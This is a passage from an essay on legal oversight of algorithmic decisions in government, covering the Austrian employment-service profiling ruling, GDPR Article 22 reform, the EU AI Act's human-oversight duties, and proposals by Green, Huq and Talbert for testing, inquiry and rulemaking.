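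The data protection authority banned the system from January 2021. It accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision. But according to a judgment of the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), it argued that the guidelines did not bind the employment service and that nobody could review compliance with them. It also thought that some advisers might rely on the profile alone. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back to the Federal Administrative Court to reassess. That court found the system lawful in September 2025, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025).

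PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* gives the reasons for the ruling. Advisers always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing their prospects. They could see an explanation of the category and had to correct it if they disagreed, and the software could not later undo the correction. They also had to document any disagreement with the jobseeker. The service monitored advisers' changes so that managers could step in if an adviser routinely accepted the result.

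The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt such recommendations without using their discretion. The court saw no sign that the advisers would do so, given their instructions, training and supervision. These are better safeguards than a signature, but they show only how advisers were supposed to behave. The service had used the system only in a voluntary pilot before suspending it, so there was no evidence of how advisers would behave after years of routine use.

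### The proposed change to Article 22

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Steptoe's *The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection* says that the original proposal would significantly alter the EU's approach to automated decisions, in part by confirming that a company can automate a decision under Article 22 even where a person could have made it.

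Governments seem less keen on changing the structure of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a digital rights network, reports that a draft compromise among them appeared to drop those changes. The Council, which represents the governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises that position and mentions no change to automated decisions. The European Parliament had not yet adopted a position, and the institutions still had to negotiate a final text, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The existing Article 22 applies until they finish.

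### Laws that require human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems, including many used for benefits, credit and recruitment, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

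Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to make every decision. A benefits agency could automate its awards and have staff monitor the system, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to the individual decisions. Some uses have a stricter rule. For example, two people must normally confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but another part of the Digital Omnibus, adopted in June, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, 2 August 2028.

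Canada's federal government goes further for its own agencies. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts decisions by their likely impact. For the two highest levels, "the final decision must be made by a human", according to the 2021 text quoted in Green (2022), *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. There must also be specific points at which a person can intervene. Requiring a human final decision settles who has formal authority, but an official with a long queue could meet that requirement by approving every recommendation.

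### Green's objection to human oversight

Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasised that officials could use their discretion, and seven required human oversight to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although most research suggests they do it badly.

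Restrictions on solely automated decisions don't affect most of the controversial tools, because courts and child-protection agencies already leave the final choice to a person. An agency can also avoid the restrictions by adding a token reviewer. A right to human intervention afterwards helps only people who know about it and have the means to pursue it, and the help may come after they have missed a rent payment.

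Giving the reviewer real discretion may not solve the problem either. London police officers who checked matches from a live face-recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. Training can reduce automation bias without eliminating it, and explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. In experiments with judges, law students and members of the public, seeing a risk score also led people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A judge might therefore check the score carefully and still give too little thought to whether the defendant would lose his job if jailed.

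Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight makes bad tools easier to defend. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use COMPAS, the risk-assessment software in the Loomis case, provided they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that cannot change any. The court could answer that a score may change the outcome of a close case without being the only reason for it, but a court would then have to ask whether the score is accurate enough to affect someone's sentence.

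Oversight can also shift blame to frontline staff. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false face-recognition match. The three companies behind the software blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have checked the match more carefully, but they had not chosen to buy the software. The Austrian employment service similarly praised its algorithm as objective and precise but called it merely a "second opinion" when people objected.

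### Approval before use

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they adopt it, and would ban some uses, such as police face recognition. For other uses, agencies would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. They could largely automate decisions that need little discretion if the algorithm is trustworthy, and should not use an untrustworthy algorithm for decisions that need a lot. In cases between these two, people would decide alone unless tests showed that the algorithm helped them.

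The agency would have to test people and the algorithm together, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the tool. Green's model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the tool.

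Some later evidence is more favourable to human oversight than Green's review. In Grimon and Mills's randomised trial, social workers protected children better when they had access to a risk score, even though they could ignore it. Green had already acknowledged that staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's errors. These results weaken the general claim that oversight fails, but they also support testing each tool with the people who will use it. The Austrian court trusted training and monitoring more than Green would, although it had no comparable test of the advisers.

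A more serious objection is that Green would leave people to decide alone until an agency proves that an algorithm helps, even where people decide badly. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than a simple algorithm. Delaying an algorithm there for two years of tests and hearings would also do harm, much of it to the defendants whom those judges needlessly detained. An agency could reduce this problem by testing its existing decisions against the same standard as the proposed tool.

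Short experiments may also miss the reliance that develops over years, so approval would have to be provisional. A small council may be unable to run them, though it could use another council's results if its staff and cases were similar.

### The duty to inquire

British administrative law may offer a way to question a tool even when an official makes the final decision. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) bases this argument on a dispute over schools in Tameside, in northern England. A newly elected council decided to keep its selective grammar schools instead of carrying out an approved plan to replace them. Because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, the education secretary thought the council could not select pupils in time and ordered it to follow the plan.

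Lord Diplock, one of the judges who heard the case, thought the minister had not informed himself properly. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonable selection without them. Public authorities therefore have a duty to take reasonable steps to get the information they need to make a decision.

Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, this duty should cover the suitability and reliability of the AI as well as the facts of the case. Suppose a council refuses housing support after a model rates an applicant's account as implausible. On Huq's argument, the council might need to know whether anyone had tested the model on people with irregular earnings, and how often it was wrong about them. The more heavily officials relied on the rating, the more the council would have to find out. The model's developers would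 then have to produce evidence about choices they made that the official never saw.

The duty is limited because the authority decides what to investigate, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. A court won't intervene just because another test would have been sensible. Craig, an administrative law scholar whom Huq discusses, suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a tool, the more a rational decision depends on information about it.

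A council that commissioned one respectable test would probably satisfy the existing standard, even if the test did not cover the applicant's circumstances. An applicant would also have to know that the council had used a model. No court has to accept Huq's extension of the Tameside duty, but it has the advantage of applying to assisted decisions, which Article 22C leaves out.

### Software as a rule

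Talbert argues that some software settings in the United States should go through the public procedure for regulations. This argument depends on whether the settings work as binding rules. Federal law exempts rules about an agency's internal organisation or procedure from this process. But courts also look at whether a measure binds officials in practice, and a mandatory program can bind them without an explicit order.

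Talbert would apply the argument only where staff must use the system in decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests, where its design limits legally permitted lines of reasoning across many cases, and where the restricted reasoning becomes part of the official record that courts review. The agency would then have to disclose the main design features and consider public comment before making major changes.

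The third condition targets systems like eCAT, because a judge can't learn from their written explanations about a lawful argument that the program never offered. An agency could reply that the program only organises an individual assessment. Talbert answers that an examiner can't adjust the program's limits to fit a case, however unusual the claimant.

Talbert considers the removal of "release" from ICE's detention tool an even stronger example because it eliminated a possible recommendation. But it fits the three conditions less well than eCAT does. Supervisors could still release people, so the government could argue that the change didn't bind them, though the fall in releases suggests that it had a practical effect. It is also doubtful that the tool shaped the record before the court, because immigration judges didn't see its results. The test could therefore miss a tool whose results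 judges never see, even though it was designed to find choices that software hides from them.
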